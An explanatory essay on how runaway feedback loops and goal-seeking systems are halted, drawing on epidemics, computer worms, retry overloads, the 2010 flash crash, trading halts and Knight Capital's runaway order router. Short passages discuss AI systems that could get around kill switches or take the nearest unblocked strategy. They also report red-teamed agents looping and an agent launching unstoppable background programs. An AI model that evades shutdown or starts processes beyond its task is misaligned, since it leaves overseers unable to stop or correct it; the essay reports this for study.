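# Stopping runaway loops and stopping goal-seeking systems

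## What separates a runaway loop from a system that pursues a goal?

In a runaway loop, each event causes, on average, more than one further event of the same kind. Examples include epidemics, bank runs, and market crashes in which selling causes more selling. A goal-seeking system changes its methods when conditions change so that it still reaches the same result. Animals and companies do this. AI agents, which are programs that run on a language model and take actions through tools over many steps to complete a task, also do it to a degree that researchers are still measuring. Both loops and goal-seekers can do serious damage and can set off a cascade, which is the spread of a failure or a runaway loop through linked parts of a system. People try to stop both with much the same devices, but the two may react very differently to being stopped.

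### Filings, bubbles and frogs

A simple way to tell them apart is to block the system's path and see whether it finds another. The psychologist William James illustrated this test in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890 (James, 1918), by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly straight to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never slide round the edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if somebody builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round.

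James draws the same contrast with air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles released at the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface. Under an upturned jar full of water, they rise and lodge beneath its base, although moving down past the rim would free them. A frog in the same spot swims up, hits the glass, explores, then goes back down and comes out under the rim. James wrote, "Again the fixed end, the varying means!" The filings and the bubbles follow a fixed path, and where they end up depends on what they run into.

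James wanted a criterion for the presence of mind, but predicting what a halt will do doesn't require one. In one of his own cases, an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and the right foot wipes it off. After the experimenter amputates that foot, the stump sometimes just moves through the air, but often the left foot comes across and wipes off the acid. A spinal cord without a brain can therefore sometimes pass James's test, so varying the means need not involve any understanding. The obstacle also differs from Romeo's wall because it is damage to the frog itself. This difference matters because some halts block a system's path and others disable the system.

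### Gain

Loops multiply, unlike filings and bubbles, and the number that matters for them is the gain, R, which is the average number of further events that each event causes. Suppose 100 investors sell in a panic, and compare a market where each sale prompts two more with one where each sale prompts 0.8 more.

| Round | New sales at R = 2 | New sales at R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
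| 1 | 200 | 80 |
| 2 | 400 | 64 |
| 3 | 800 | 51 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 41 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 33 |
| Total so far | 6,300 | 369 |

At R = 2 the total grows until the market runs out of sellers or something else changes. At R = 0.8 it approaches 500 but never exceeds it. This is because one event causes R events in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on, and for any R below 1 the series R + R² + R³ + … adds up to R/(1 − R). Each original event therefore leads to 4 further events at R = 0.8, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99, so a loop can do a lot of harm even if R stays below 1.

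*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) estimates R for a real market, using mid-price changes from 1998 to 2010 in E-mini S&P 500 futures, a heavily traded contract on the American share index. The data include the flash crash of May 2010. The paper fits a model in which each price change either comes from outside news or follows from an earlier price change. Below the threshold, R is also the share of all events that earlier events triggered. The estimate rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 onwards. By the formula above, the average outside shock caused less than half a further price change in 1998 and more than two from 2007 onwards. The estimate assumes that news arrives at a steady rate within windows of 10 to 30 minutes, so a burst of real news inside a window could be mistaken for feedback.

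When R is above 1, growth is likely, but Filimonov and Sornette point out that a chain started by a single event can still die out. In the standard version of their model, about one chain in five dies out by chance when R = 2.

Epidemiologists use the same number. The UK government defined R for COVID-19 as the average number of secondary infections that one infected person causes, and noted that it falls when people have fewer contacts. Halting the loop means pushing R below 1, and how hard that is depends on where R starts. *Maths in a minute* (2024), an explainer from the online mathematics magazine *Plus*, gives 0.9 to 2.1 for seasonal flu and 12 to 18 for measles in an unvaccinated population. To stop a disease with R = 2, health authorities must prevent just over half of the infections that would otherwise happen. For measles, they must prevent at least 11 in every 12.

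### The trouble with a ball in a bowl

We can easily recognise fixed ends and varying means in a frog, but defining them is harder. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system, without reference to minds, as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set of starting points, even when something disturbs it along the way. Flint calls the larger set the basin of attraction.

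His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If a programmer overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the answer comes out the same. Billiard balls in motion lack this property, so if someone moves one of them, they all come to rest somewhere else. A team of builders has it to a high degree, and will rebuild a wall in the morning if someone takes it down overnight.

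Even a ball in a valley can recover from a disturbance, since it rolls back to the bottom after a push. Flint counts the ball as a weak optimizing system. He then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the ball, gravity alone would leave it resting there, but a capable robot lifts it over. Flint sees the difference as one of degree, because the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance.

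This definition is fair as physics, but it blurs the distinction that matters for stopping things. A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that it counts a pandemic and runaway global warming as optimizing systems, although these are very different risks from AI and need very different solutions. The reviewer suggested adding learning, meaning that an agent can steer towards its result in a whole class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The objection seems right, because a push and a barrier differ in more than size. After a push, the old behaviour still leads to the old result, but once a barrier is up, the system can reach that result only by changing its behaviour.

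### A causal test

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned that point into a formal definition in *Discovering Agents*. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Their counterexample is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

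In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of a strip of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. The experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. The chances of getting the cheese by going left and right swap, so a mouse that is after cheese switches to the left, while a clockwork mouse that always turns right doesn't change.

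As a control, the experimenter also cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its position, so the mouse lands in the same place whatever it does. If its choices still track the cheese, some reflex is driving them. A response counts as acting for the sake of the result only if it disappears when the choice makes no difference.

The timing of the change also matters. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions that an agent knows about before it settles on a policy from those that come afterwards, when it can no longer adapt. A surprise halt comes afterwards, but a system can take a standing rule about when it will be halted into account from the start. In one of their examples, a human can override the agent's decisions, and the best policy generally depends on how the override works.

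The test has some odd results. A thermostat fails it because it would behave the same way if the heater were rewired to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a reinforcement-learning system (one that learns by trial and reward) as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy can no longer change once training ends.

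AI agents built on language models are less clear-cut, since they can read an error message and try something else without further training. Whether they do so reliably has to be tested. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which builds on Kenton and colleagues, makes this ability part of its definition of agency, requiring a system to adapt in a way that maintains or improves its performance towards the objective. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests something close to this on agents that work through a computer's command line. It uses pairs of tasks in which an assumption behind the agent's strategy stops being true while the task remains solvable, and examines whether the agent revises its strategy.

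Some researchers doubt that such tests measure anything objective. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system counts as an agent always depends on prior choices: where its boundary lies, which causal variables to include, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. An observer can choose to say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Kenton and colleagues concede that their own method can find different agents in the same system when the modeller picks different variables. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They also see a practical problem when there are two mice, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible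 decisions. The same problem arises when AI systems interact.

An operator who only needs to stop a system can avoid much of this problem by naming a result and an intervention in advance, applying the intervention, and watching whether the result comes back. This test shows whether the halt works against that result, even if it doesn't settle what the system's goal really is. It can still mislead if the operator chooses the boundary of the system badly. For example, an exchange that suspends trading in one share may conclude that a loop has stopped, when a fund has got around the suspension by selling a related contract elsewhere.

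### Two meanings of "responsive"

A process can be called responsive to intervention in two nearly opposite senses. It may be stoppable, meaning that an available intervention would end it before the harm is done. Or it may adapt to the intervention. The adaptation that matters here is compensation, a change in a system's behaviour that restores the result an intervention had removed. Stoppability and compensation are independent, and all four combinations occur.

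| | Compensates | Does not compensate |
|---|---|---|
| Stoppable | Flint's robot, which lifts the ball over a barrier but stops when someone cuts its wires | An outbreak with R = 2, when health measures prevent 60% of infections and R falls to 0.8 |
| Not stoppable | A tree, when the only tool is a saw: cut it at the base and it sprouts a new trunk | Measles with R = 12, when the same measures bring R down only to 4.8 |

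The tree, also Flint's example, shows that a system can compensate without a plan or a central controller. The measles outbreak has no goal and does not counteract the measures against it, which fail because they are too weak. Both properties depend on the intervention available. A chainsaw and a stump grinder would move the tree up a row, and an effective vaccination campaign would do the same for measles if it came in time.

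Here, a halt is any intervention meant to stop a process. A circuit breaker is a resettable automatic halt that trips when a measured quantity, such as the fall in a share index, crosses a threshold. A kill switch stops a system outright until someone restarts it. Flint's robot makes its system much harder to stop with a barrier, yet one wrong bit in the robot's code can leave it inert. This weakness makes a kill switch appealing, but it helps only as long as the robot does nothing to protect its wires. AI safety researchers worry that a system that loses one route to its goal will take the next best one still open, a pattern they call the nearest unblocked strategy. Such a system could also try to get around a kill switch. But a system could in principle be very resourceful at getting around barriers and still be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction or shutdown without working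 against it.

A runaway loop can be hard to stop even though it does not counteract attempts to stop it. The measles outbreak shows this, because a loop can grow too fast for any available measure to halt it. Nor is a system that pursues a goal always hard to stop. The robot compensates for every barrier but still stops when someone cuts a wire. For AI systems that trade, negotiate and write software with one another, the question is whether catastrophic failure depends mainly on whether a system compensates for attempts to stop it, or whether speed and scale matter more.

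## How does a runaway loop end when nobody stops it?

A runaway loop needs something to spread to, such as uninfected people or investors who still hold shares. Each event uses up some of this supply, so the gain falls as the loop grows, and most loops eventually stop on their own. But they often stop only after doing most of the damage they could have done. Some loops in computing don't stop at all, because more of what they need keeps arriving.

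### The logistic curve

The simplest model of a loop that fills up its surroundings is the logistic equation:

dI/dt = rI(1 − I/N)

For a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, I is the number of machines infected, N is the number that can catch the worm, and r is the initial growth rate. While I is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of 0.69/r. Later, more and more copies land on machines that already have the worm, so the bracket shrinks towards zero, and growth stops when I reaches N.

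The slowdown comes late. A loop that has reached 10% of its targets is still growing at 90% of its original rate, so the early part of the curve shows almost no sign of a limit. Going from 10% to 90% takes only about 6.3 of the loop's original doubling times.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 followed this curve closely for its first few minutes. It attacked machines running Microsoft's SQL Server database software by sending copies of itself to random internet addresses. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed its spread from traffic that arrived at monitored blocks of addresses. Their technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second.

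A rough calculation explains that speed. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and at least 75,000 of them, or about one in 57,000, belonged to vulnerable machines. Early on, each infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second, so it found a new victim roughly every 14 seconds. At that rate, the number of infected machines would have doubled about every 10 seconds, or slightly faster if more than 75,000 machines were vulnerable, which the researchers thought likely.

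With one machine infected at the start and a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, a pure logistic curve would pass 90% infection in under three minutes. The real worm reached the limits of the network first. After about three minutes, infected machines were sending more than 55 million scans a second across the internet. The scanning rate then levelled off abruptly because many networks had no bandwidth left and some had shut down under the load. At the early average of 4,000 scans a second each, about 14,000 machines would have been enough to produce that much traffic. The full 75,000 could have produced over five times as much if the network had been able to carry it.

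Slammer began to run short of bandwidth because of its own traffic, but this delayed the end of its spread by only a few minutes and protected hardly any machines. The worm still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes of its release. Network administrators began blocking its traffic within the hour, which relieved the congestion, but by then almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

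A fast loop isn't necessarily a large one, because r and N are separate numbers. Moore and colleagues compare Slammer with Code Red, a 2001 worm whose infections doubled about every 37 minutes. Code Red was more than 200 times slower, but it infected over 359,000 machines, probably more than Slammer did.

### How many escape

In the logistic model, every infected machine keeps scanning, so the worm eventually finds all the others. In many other loops, each participant is active for a while and then drops out. A flu patient recovers, and an investor runs out of assets to sell. Such a loop can die out before reaching every possible target, and we can work out how many it misses with a short argument.

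Suppose that each participant prompts R others on average before dropping out, and that these others are a random pick from the whole population, including people whom the loop has already reached. Let z be the share of the population that the loop reaches in the end. In a population of N people, zN participants send out RzN prompts between them, which comes to Rz prompts per person. If the prompts land at random, the chance that a given person receives none is e^(−Rz). The people who receive none are the ones who escape, and they make up a share 1 − z of the population, so:

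z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

Since z appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is to guess a value, put it into the right side and repeat with the result. For R = 2, a first guess of 0.5 gives 0.63, then 0.72, 0.76 and 0.78, and the values settle at about 0.80. When R is 1 or less, the only solution is zero, so a small outbreak stays small.

| R at the start | Share reached when the gain has fallen to 1 | Share reached in the end |
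|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |

The middle column is there because the gain at any moment is R multiplied by the share of people the loop hasn't reached. With R = 2, the gain drops to 1 once the loop has reached half the population. The number of active participants peaks at that point and then falls, but at first each of them still prompts almost one more, so the loop reaches another 30% of the population before it dies out.

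The panic from the previous section works the same way if the market is finite. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 investors start selling, and each sale at first prompts two more. The number of new sellers per round peaks at about 1,560 in the sixth round, and by the end of that round about 5,470 investors have sold. About 2,530 more sell after the peak, and about 2,000 never sell. If an exchange saw selling slow down in round seven and concluded that the worst was over, it would be right about the pace, but almost a third of all sales come after the peak.

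The equation assumes that everyone is equally easy to reach and that contacts are random. Real contacts cluster among friends, neighbours and funds with similar holdings, so many of them go to those the loop has already reached, and the formula tends to overstate the final share. It also applies only to loops that get going. The chance that a chain started by a single event survives equals z, because it satisfies the same equation, so at R = 2 about one chain in five dies out early.

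Even allowing for these simplifications, waiting is a poor strategy against a loop with a gain of 2. Waiting makes more sense when R is barely above 1, since a loop with R = 1.1 reaches less than a fifth of the population before it dies out.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

All of this assumes that the loop uses up something that doesn't come back. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes a type of computer outage in which that assumption fails. In a metastable failure, a brief shock overloads a service, and the overload then sustains itself after the shock has passed.

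Retries are the most common reason. When a program doesn't get an answer from a server in time, it usually sends the request again. This is sensible for a single lost request, but when the server is slow because it is overloaded, every retry adds to the load.

For example, a server might be able to answer 1,000 requests a second while its users send 600. If a user's program gets no answer within two seconds, it tries again, up to twice, so one request can turn into three. The server works through its queue in order, including requests the sender has abandoned. Then a burst of traffic brings 1,500 new requests a second.

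The queue grows by 500 requests a second. If the burst ends within four seconds, at most 2,000 requests are waiting, and the server's spare capacity of 400 a second clears them within five seconds. If the burst lasts much longer, new requests wait more than two seconds and the programs start to retry, and from then on the server is busy producing answers that arrive too late.

| Situation | New requests per second | Total with retries | Answers in time |
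|---|---|---|---|
| Before the burst | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| After the burst | 600 | 1,800 | Almost none |
| Operators switch off retries | 600 | 600 | 600, once the queue clears |
| Operators admit half the users | 300 | 900 | 300, once the queue clears |

The second row describes the metastable state. User traffic is back to normal at 600 requests per second, but each request now arrives three times, and the server can't handle 1,800 per second. The loop has saturated in the sense that the load has stopped growing, because programs give up after the third attempt. But the load is still above the server's capacity, and new requests from users keep the loop going.

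Operators can end the loop by getting total requests, including retries, below 1,000 a second. If they turn off retries, the server can handle normal traffic again. If they leave retries on, they must keep new requests below 333 a second until the queue is empty, and can then let everyone back in. This server recovers from any burst when new requests stay below 333 a second. Between 333 and 1,000, it works normally until a large enough burst starts the loop, and Bronson and colleagues call this the vulnerable state.

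Operators run their systems in the vulnerable state on purpose, because it is cheaper. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If its operator adds a cache, which stores ready-made answers and handles 90% of requests, the system can support 3,000 requests a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

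Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that fit this pattern or plausibly did. These included at least 4 of the 15 major outages over the previous decade at Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing provider. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or latent bugs, and load spikes played a part in about 35% of the incidents. Retries sustained more than half of the failures.

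These loops usually ended when a person reduced the load. In over 55% of the cases, engineers shed load by dropping requests, slowing users down or otherwise changing the workload. Others rebooted servers to empty their queues, added capacity or changed a policy. An Amazon outage in April 2011 began with a change to the network's configuration and lasted almost 67 hours. Engineers rolled back the change, but they also shed load, added capacity and changed policies. Retries also sustained an IBM outage in June 2021, which lasted more than three days.

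The shortest case in the collection lasted about ten minutes. It was a 2020 overload at Ably, a messaging service, and it ended when engineers removed the trigger, a spike in some resource-intensive operations. Huang and colleagues note that the service had been operating in the stable state, in which a system recovers once the trigger is gone.

These cases can't show how often overloads persist, because companies rarely publish reports about overloads that clear up on their own. The classification also involves judgement, since many reports leave out details. But there is little doubt about the mechanism, because Huang and colleagues reproduced it in three test applications. They also found that vulnerability varies with the size and length of the trigger, just as the length of the burst decides the outcome in the example above.

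Researchers disagree somewhat about how surprising metastable failures should be. Bronson and colleagues describe them as black swans, events that nothing in the past points to and that are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Brooker (2021) praises their paper in a blog post but thinks it overstates its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew these problems well. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, are more hopeful about prediction. They combine queueing theory, simulation and emulation of the service to work out the conditions under which it becomes vulnerable. If this works for large systems, engineers could find their own equivalent of the 333 in the example before it causes an outage.

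### Conversations that nobody ends

AI agents can also get into loops, and there are two incompatible accounts of how the best-documented case ended. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a group of AI agents email accounts, persistent memory and access to the chat platform Discord, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. One researcher told two of the agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They did, and during the exchange they designed a protocol for coordinating with each other.

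According to the February 2026 text of *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, before the agents' owner intervened. According to the project's web version, it lasted about an hour on 8 February, and then the agents shut down the scheduled tasks that kept it going. The web version gives no token count, but it links to the logged messages and appears to be a correction, so its account is probably right. If so, the agents ended the loop themselves, before anything ran out and without anyone intervening.

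Each message in this conversation produced one reply, so the gain was exactly 1. The conversation could continue indefinitely but would not grow, so it was not strictly a runaway loop. In another test, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file that each check would modify. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. An agent given an ordinary instruction to check email and respond when appropriate also kept answering the same messages until the researchers restricted it to unread ones.

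The experiment with Ash and Flux grew out of a false alarm. The owner saw two agents replying to each other, thought they were in an infinite loop and took Flux down. But a user had been stepping in every few messages to make them write more. A burst of outside news can distort Filimonov and Sornette's market estimates in the same way.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, so their cases don't show how common the failures are. They also set up the relay on purpose, and 60,000 tokens is a small amount. Mumega's *What 1.191B Tokens Taught Us About Agent Supervision* (2026), a company's account of its own mistake, describes a loop that used far more tokens. Mumega had a rule that whenever a worker agent reported progress, its supervisor should acknowledge the report and immediately assign the next step. On 9 May 2026, the resulting loop ran without a stop condition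 for about six hours and used roughly 1.19 billion tokens.

Mumega reported these figures itself. The numbered actions in its records run from 85 to 172. If each number stands for one step, the loop took a step only about every four minutes and used an average of more than 13 million tokens per step. An alarm triggered by accelerating activity could easily miss a loop like this, but a cap on total spending would catch it.

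## How do trading halts and other circuit breakers stop a loop, and how well do they work?

The spending cap that would have stopped Mumega's loop is a circuit breaker, which has four parts: a measured quantity, a threshold, an action and a reset. A household circuit breaker measures current. When the current gets too high, the breaker opens a switch to cut the circuit, and somebody closes the switch again after unplugging the faulty kettle.

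| Breaker | Measured quantity | Threshold | Action | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | Fall in the S&P 500 index since the previous day's close | 7%, 13% or 20% | All trading in US shares stops | After 15 minutes, or the next trading day at 20% |
| Automatic load shedding on a power grid | Frequency of the alternating current | A set distance below normal | Some consumers lose power | Operators reconnect them |
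| Software circuit breaker | Failed requests to a server | Engineers choose it | The calling program stops sending requests | A trial request succeeds |

The software circuit breaker, which Michael Nygard popularised in *Release It!* (2007), deals with the retry problem from the previous section. It stops a program from calling an overloaded server, which gives the server time to clear its queue. Some researchers propose similar breakers for AI agents.

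### How much a breaker has to block

A breaker can stop a loop without blocking everything. Suppose it prevents a share b of the events that would otherwise happen. The gain then falls from R to (1 − b)R, which has to be below 1:

(1 − b)R < 1, which means b > 1 − 1/R

The breaker must therefore block more than half of events at R = 2 and more than 90% at R = 10. The same formula gives the share of the population that a loop reaches before its gain falls to 1, because an event that lands on someone already affected has the same effect on the loop as a blocked event.

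Blocking exactly half at R = 2 only stops the growth. How far the breaker goes beyond the minimum makes a big difference to the damage, as the selling panic from the first section shows. It started with 100 sales, and with R = 2 and plenty of investors left to sell, it reached 800 sales in round three. If a breaker trips at that point and stays on, the rest of the panic looks like this:

| Share of sales blocked | New gain | Further sales |
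|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2 | Keep growing, but more slowly |
| 50% | 1 | About 800 every round |
| 60% | 0.8 | 3,200 in total |
| 75% | 0.5 | 800 in total |
| 90% | 0.2 | 200 in total |

How early a breaker trips can matter more than what share of sales it blocks. Blocking 75% of sales after round three limits the whole panic to 2,300 sales, while blocking 90% after round five allows 7,100.

The formula counts only the events that a breaker prevents, not sales that investors move to another exchange or delay until trading reopens.

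The breaker also has to stay on long enough. At a gain of 0.5, sales fall from 800 per round to 400 and then 200. If the breaker resets at that point and nothing else has changed, the gain goes back to 2, and two rounds later sales are at 800 again. A short halt can therefore end a loop only if something lowers the gain during the halt.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The best-known short halt lasted five seconds, during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US shares, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

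Prices had been falling for much of the day on news of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for its shareholdings. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon wanted to sell them. Other buyers were scarce, so the firms passed the contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds before the halt, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading also sped up the sell program, which sold faster as volume rose and did not distinguish real demand from firms reselling the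 same contracts to one another.

The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. By then, the buy orders waiting in the market had dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

At 2:45:28 p.m. a breaker called Stop Logic paused trading for five seconds at CME, the exchange where the E-Mini trades. Lee, Cheng and Koh (2011) explain in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010?* that Stop Logic is meant to keep stop-loss orders from setting each other off. Many investors leave these orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. In a thin market, one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic suspends trades when they would take place outside a set price range. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades could take place. Trading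 resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied, and soon afterwards the E-Mini began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-Mini had stopped. Lee and colleagues report that Procter & Gamble reached its lowest price almost two minutes later, at 2:47:15. The consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54.

The New York Stock Exchange had its own circuit breaker for individual stocks, which slowed trading after a sharp move. It tripped for Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and for Accenture at 2:46:10, but both stocks hit their lows more than a minute later because trading continued on other exchanges. Lee and colleagues think the slowdown may have made matters worse by driving buyers out of the market when they were most needed.

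According to the CFTC and SEC, many trading firms that normally stood ready to buy had also programmed their own systems to pause trading after a large price move. This was sensible for each firm, but when many stopped together, almost nobody was left to buy. Some sell orders then met only placeholder bids of a cent or so, which nobody had expected to result in a trade. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, that had taken place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier. By 3 p.m. most prices were close to where they had been before the crash.

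### Did the pause end the crash?

The timing suggests that the pause stopped the fall. Preliminary slides from the SEC (2010) date the rebound to the pause, and CME Group (2010) said in a statement that Stop Logic had worked as designed and had been effective. CME had an interest in that conclusion, but the fund's trading is better evidence for it. The fund had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when the pause came, and its program sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while prices were rising. So the fall ended even though the largest seller still had contracts to sell.

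The pause could also have lowered the loop's gain, which a short halt needs to do to work. It interrupted the rapid resale that was driving up volume and gave buyers time to place orders. The CFTC and SEC staff found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five seconds.

Even so, we can't tell from this one case what would have happened without the pause. A breaker that trips at extreme prices will often trip near the turning point, so prices will often rebound right after a halt even if the halt does nothing. Bargain hunters might have arrived a few seconds later anyway. Accenture's share price recovered from one cent without a pause that covered every exchange trading it. But that recovery isn't independent evidence, because traders who profit from gaps between futures and shares would have helped pull share prices up once the futures had turned.

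A better test would need many episodes. It could compare price falls that barely tripped the breaker with similar falls that narrowly missed it, to see whether prices recovered faster after the falls that triggered a halt.

In an earlier study, Lee and colleagues instead simulated a market of market makers, trend-following programs and small investors. They found that changing the rules during trading tended to cause more disruption than it resolved. That result depends on how the simulated traders adjust to a new rule, which the researchers had to choose. Still, it fits what happened to shares that afternoon, when breakers tripped at different times in different places. A simultaneous halt across all linked markets might have had a different effect.

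People also disagree about what started the crash. CME Group pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. These figures don't rule out the program as the trigger, since a loop with a high gain needs only a small push, and the program was set to trade at 9% of volume.

### The US halts since then

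US exchanges introduced market-wide breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, but the breakers didn't trip in the 2010 flash crash. The lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the index fell slightly less than that. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have halted trading.

The current thresholds date from 2013. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the close. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. On 6 May 2010 the S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its lowest point, so today's rules would have halted the market.

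Within weeks of the flash crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on a new pause for single shares. Its successor, Limit Up–Limit Down, sets a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is usually 5% either way for large companies, and it is 10% for most other shares above $3. Exchanges can't carry out trades outside the band, but trading inside it continues. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes on every exchange, so the share can't keep falling elsewhere, as Accenture did.

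The market-wide breakers halted trading on only five days between 1988 and 2020. One was in October 1997, and the other four were in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. All four halts in 2020 were at the 7% threshold.

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the day before |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2020 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March 2020 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March 2020 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
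| 18 March 2020 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had tripped the breaker. Worsening news gave investors good reasons to sell, so the lower closes don't show that the halts failed. Three of the halts came within about five minutes of the opening, as prices adjusted to overnight events. The breaker trips when prices fall far enough, whether the cause is bad news or selling that feeds on itself. A 15-minute halt can interrupt that feedback, but investors will still have the bad news to react to when trading reopens.

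A working group of exchanges and market participants reviewed these events in 2021 and concluded that the halts had worked as intended and helped calm the market. Its members included the people who ran the breakers, and like any study of a market-wide halt, its review had no unhalted shares for comparison.

In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) used Nasdaq order data to compare trading in single shares with and without a pause. They found that pauses tended to break price trends and help prices absorb information. But prices were more volatile afterwards, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Pauses therefore seem better suited to stopping a loop than to calming the market.

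Pausing single shares can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and normally trade at about the value of the basket. With some funds and shares paused and others trading, traders struggled to work out what a fund was worth and to buy it when it was too cheap, and some funds' prices fell far below the value of their holdings. Lee and colleagues had warned four years earlier about breakers that trip unevenly. The prospect of a halt may also give traders a reason to sell early. This magnet effect was a prominent explanation for the failure of China's market-wide breaker in January 2016.

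### Knight Capital and the missing switch

All these breakers belong to exchanges, but a trading firm also needs a way to stop its own computers. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital had no working way to stop its main order router, and it lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

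Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg would still stop.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that flag started Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending small orders because it had no count to make it stop. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

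Knight's router kept sending small orders without stopping, much like the background programs that the agent Ash started without a stopping condition. This was not a runaway loop, because the small orders didn't generate further customer orders. The router averaged about 1,500 trades a second.

Knight could have caught the error before it did any damage. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

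The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in positions. At the average pace, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. Senior staff saw positions building up in the account when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limit, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Of the four parts, Knight had a measured quantity and a threshold but no action attached to them.

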